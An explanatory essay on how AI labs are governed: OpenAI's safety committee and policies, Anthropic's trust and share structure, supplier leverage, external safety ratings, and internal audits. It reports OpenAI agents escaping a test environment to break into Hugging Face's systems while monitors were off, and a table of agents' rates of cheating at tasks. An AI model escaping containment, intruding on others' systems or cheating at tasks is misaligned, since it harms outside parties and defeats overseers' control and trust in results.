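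The power to halt releases also does not prevent damage that a model does during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched the server and resumed testing three days later.

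OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the break-in, and only did so after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. OpenAI says its safety committee is overseeing the investigation, but nobody outside the company knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warnings. The committee's approval right could cover testing unreleased models as well as releasing them, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines this right.

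OpenAI has also written two safety policies. Its older Preparedness Framework requires it to stop developing a model with critical capabilities in certain areas and makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for several judgements. In May 2026 it published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California and EU law. According to Not For Private Gain, the newer framework leaves out both provisions. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the newer policy, but a reviewer who relied on the older one would have weaker legal support.

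### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gives an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, power over the choice of directors. The trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. It elects a majority of the directors through a special share, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public in November. The seven founders jointly hold another special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, which is enough to choose the other three of the board's seven directors.

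Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023, and trustees now elect their own successors to one-year terms. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees serving in October: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. The first trustees included Christiano, an AI safety researcher, but none of these four is mainly known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

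The trustees cannot stop a release themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a model was too dangerous, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected.

It is also unclear whether those directors would get to vote on the model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the board to make such decisions. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left them to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, another founder. They would tell the board and the trust before going ahead. Both members of the board's safety and risk committee hold seats that the trust fills, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters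 story, and loops (2026), *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

The trust's majority on the board is also less secure than it looks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes a rule for one of the trust's four seats. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse the change and put it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The trust therefore has a free choice over only three seats, the same number as the founders. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on the nominating committee.

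Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule its trust. Employees may care deeply about safety, since many joined the company because of it. But they also own shares, as OpenAI's staff did when they forced out most of its board in 2023.

The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is empty. Directors chosen by the trust became a majority in April 2026, Anthropic announced, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Another director chosen by the trust resigned in May. By October the trust had not replaced him, so it had chosen three of the six serving directors. loops writes that Dario Amodei could break a tie under the charter then in force. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat.

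### What shareholders can change

Ordinary shareholders have little power over any of this. Their shares together carry 49.9 percent of the general vote, and Anthropic warns in its filing that they will usually be unable to affect the outcome.

The founders' power could end before the trust's does. Their special share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain, for 90 days, in the company that holds it. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so new shareholders would need several years to replace the directors the trust does not choose. While the share exists, it follows the public shareholders' votes if most of the founders cannot agree on a vote.

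Shareholders may have another way to weaken the trust. Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, described "failsafe" rules that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust's lawyers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the required majority would grow over time. One critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that the trustees' power might mean very little if shareholders could overrule them.

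It is unclear whether the failsafe survived the share sale. loops found that the charter in force in October did not let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such rule must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret when loops wrote on 7 October. If the old rule remains and counts the founders' share, shareholders cannot form a large majority without the founders. The founders could then protect the trust from investors, but the trust would have less protection against the founders themselves.

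Anthropic has restricted some of its own models. In April 2026 it offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of the general public because the model was so good at finding security flaws. Its managers appear to have made that decision themselves, so it provides little evidence of whether the trust could have forced them to restrict the model.

### What Amazon and Google can do

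Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest outside shareholders, also sell it computing power. After the share sale, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Their shares carry no votes except where the law requires them, so neither company can elect a director or vote on a release, even though together they own more than a quarter of Anthropic.

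Suppliers' contracts with Anthropic may matter more. Zinner reports that suppliers have rights over when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, which chip deliveries trigger payments and what happens if it fails to pay rent. He found no evidence that any supplier had used these rights to pressure the company. Google also competes with Anthropic, but it would damage its own investment if it pushed the company into trouble.

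Even if no supplier makes a threat, Anthropic must pay its computing bills. Zinner puts the total at roughly $900 billion over many years. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts future leases alone at $417 billion. About $70.7 billion of the total falls due in the year after September 2026. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the share sale, enough to pay bills at that rate for about 20 months even if it earned nothing.

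Anthropic could afford a short delay. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so losing a tenth of one quarter's sales would cost it about $1.7 billion. But Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development unless other companies do too.

### How outsiders grade the labs

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on six subjects, including governance, for its *AI Safety Index*. In the winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI and Meta were in the D range. The index did not grade Microsoft. No company scored higher than a D on existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI far more capable than today's.

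SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated the same five companies' risk management in July 2025. It gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18.

The two labs without a parent company took the top two places in both ratings, as supporters of independence would expect. If the order were random, those two labs would take the top two of five places in a given rating only 10 percent of the time. But both ratings rely heavily on what companies publish, so they are not independent tests. The index also gives credit for unusual governance structures, so its scores are partly based on the assumption that those structures work. Neither rating can show what would happen if a safety team refused to approve a release that the chief executive wanted.

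Tests of the models themselves point to a different conclusion. In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat at tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Company | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
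| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google owned the lab that made both Gemini models, yet one cheated nearly eight times as often as the other, so ownership alone does not predict how a model behaves. The two models come from different generations, and Google may have trained them quite differently. The results also do not show which lab has the strongest safety reviewers, since a lab can train a well-behaved model without giving anyone the right to block its release. It would be useful to know whether anyone at Google saw a similar cheating rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash before release, and what the Launch Review forum was told.

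### Auditors who report to the board

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, thinks AI companies should copy a system that banks and other large firms already use. In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), he divides responsibility for risk among three groups. The managers and engineers who build the product must control its risks. Risk and compliance specialists advise and challenge them. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board of directors instead of the chief executive.

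Suppose a lab promises that an automated monitor will watch every dangerous test. Engineers must run the monitor, and risk specialists must decide what counts as suspicious behaviour. An auditor would later check a sample of tests to see whether the monitor was on. OpenAI's monitors did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor who found similar gaps a few months earlier could have told the safety committee directly.

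Schuett argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) that internal auditors would give directors a more accurate picture of the risks. They could also receive reports from employees who do not trust their managers. This would be especially useful to part-time directors like OpenAI's.

Schuett acknowledges several problems. Audits slow people down, and senior managers can compromise the auditors' independence, for example by influencing their pay or what they examine. Auditors also need to understand AI well enough to notice bad practice, and the people best able to do that can usually earn more building models. A company could hire outside experts for particular audits, but they would need access to some of its most closely guarded information.

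Banks' experience is a further reason for caution. Many had three lines of control before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission concluded that the division between the lines had become blurred, and that the staff who brought in revenue had more status than those meant to restrain them. The system had also given banks a false sense of security. An AI lab could easily repeat this mistake if its best-paid researchers treated audits as paperwork.

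An auditor cannot block a release, and in a lab with a parent company, the board that receives the audit may want the product as much as the managers do. At Google, auditors would report to Alphabet's directors, who can already stop a model. Audits would make it harder for those directors to claim they did not know about a problem. At OpenAI, auditors could report the same findings to a committee that can halt the release and must ignore the cost to shareholders.
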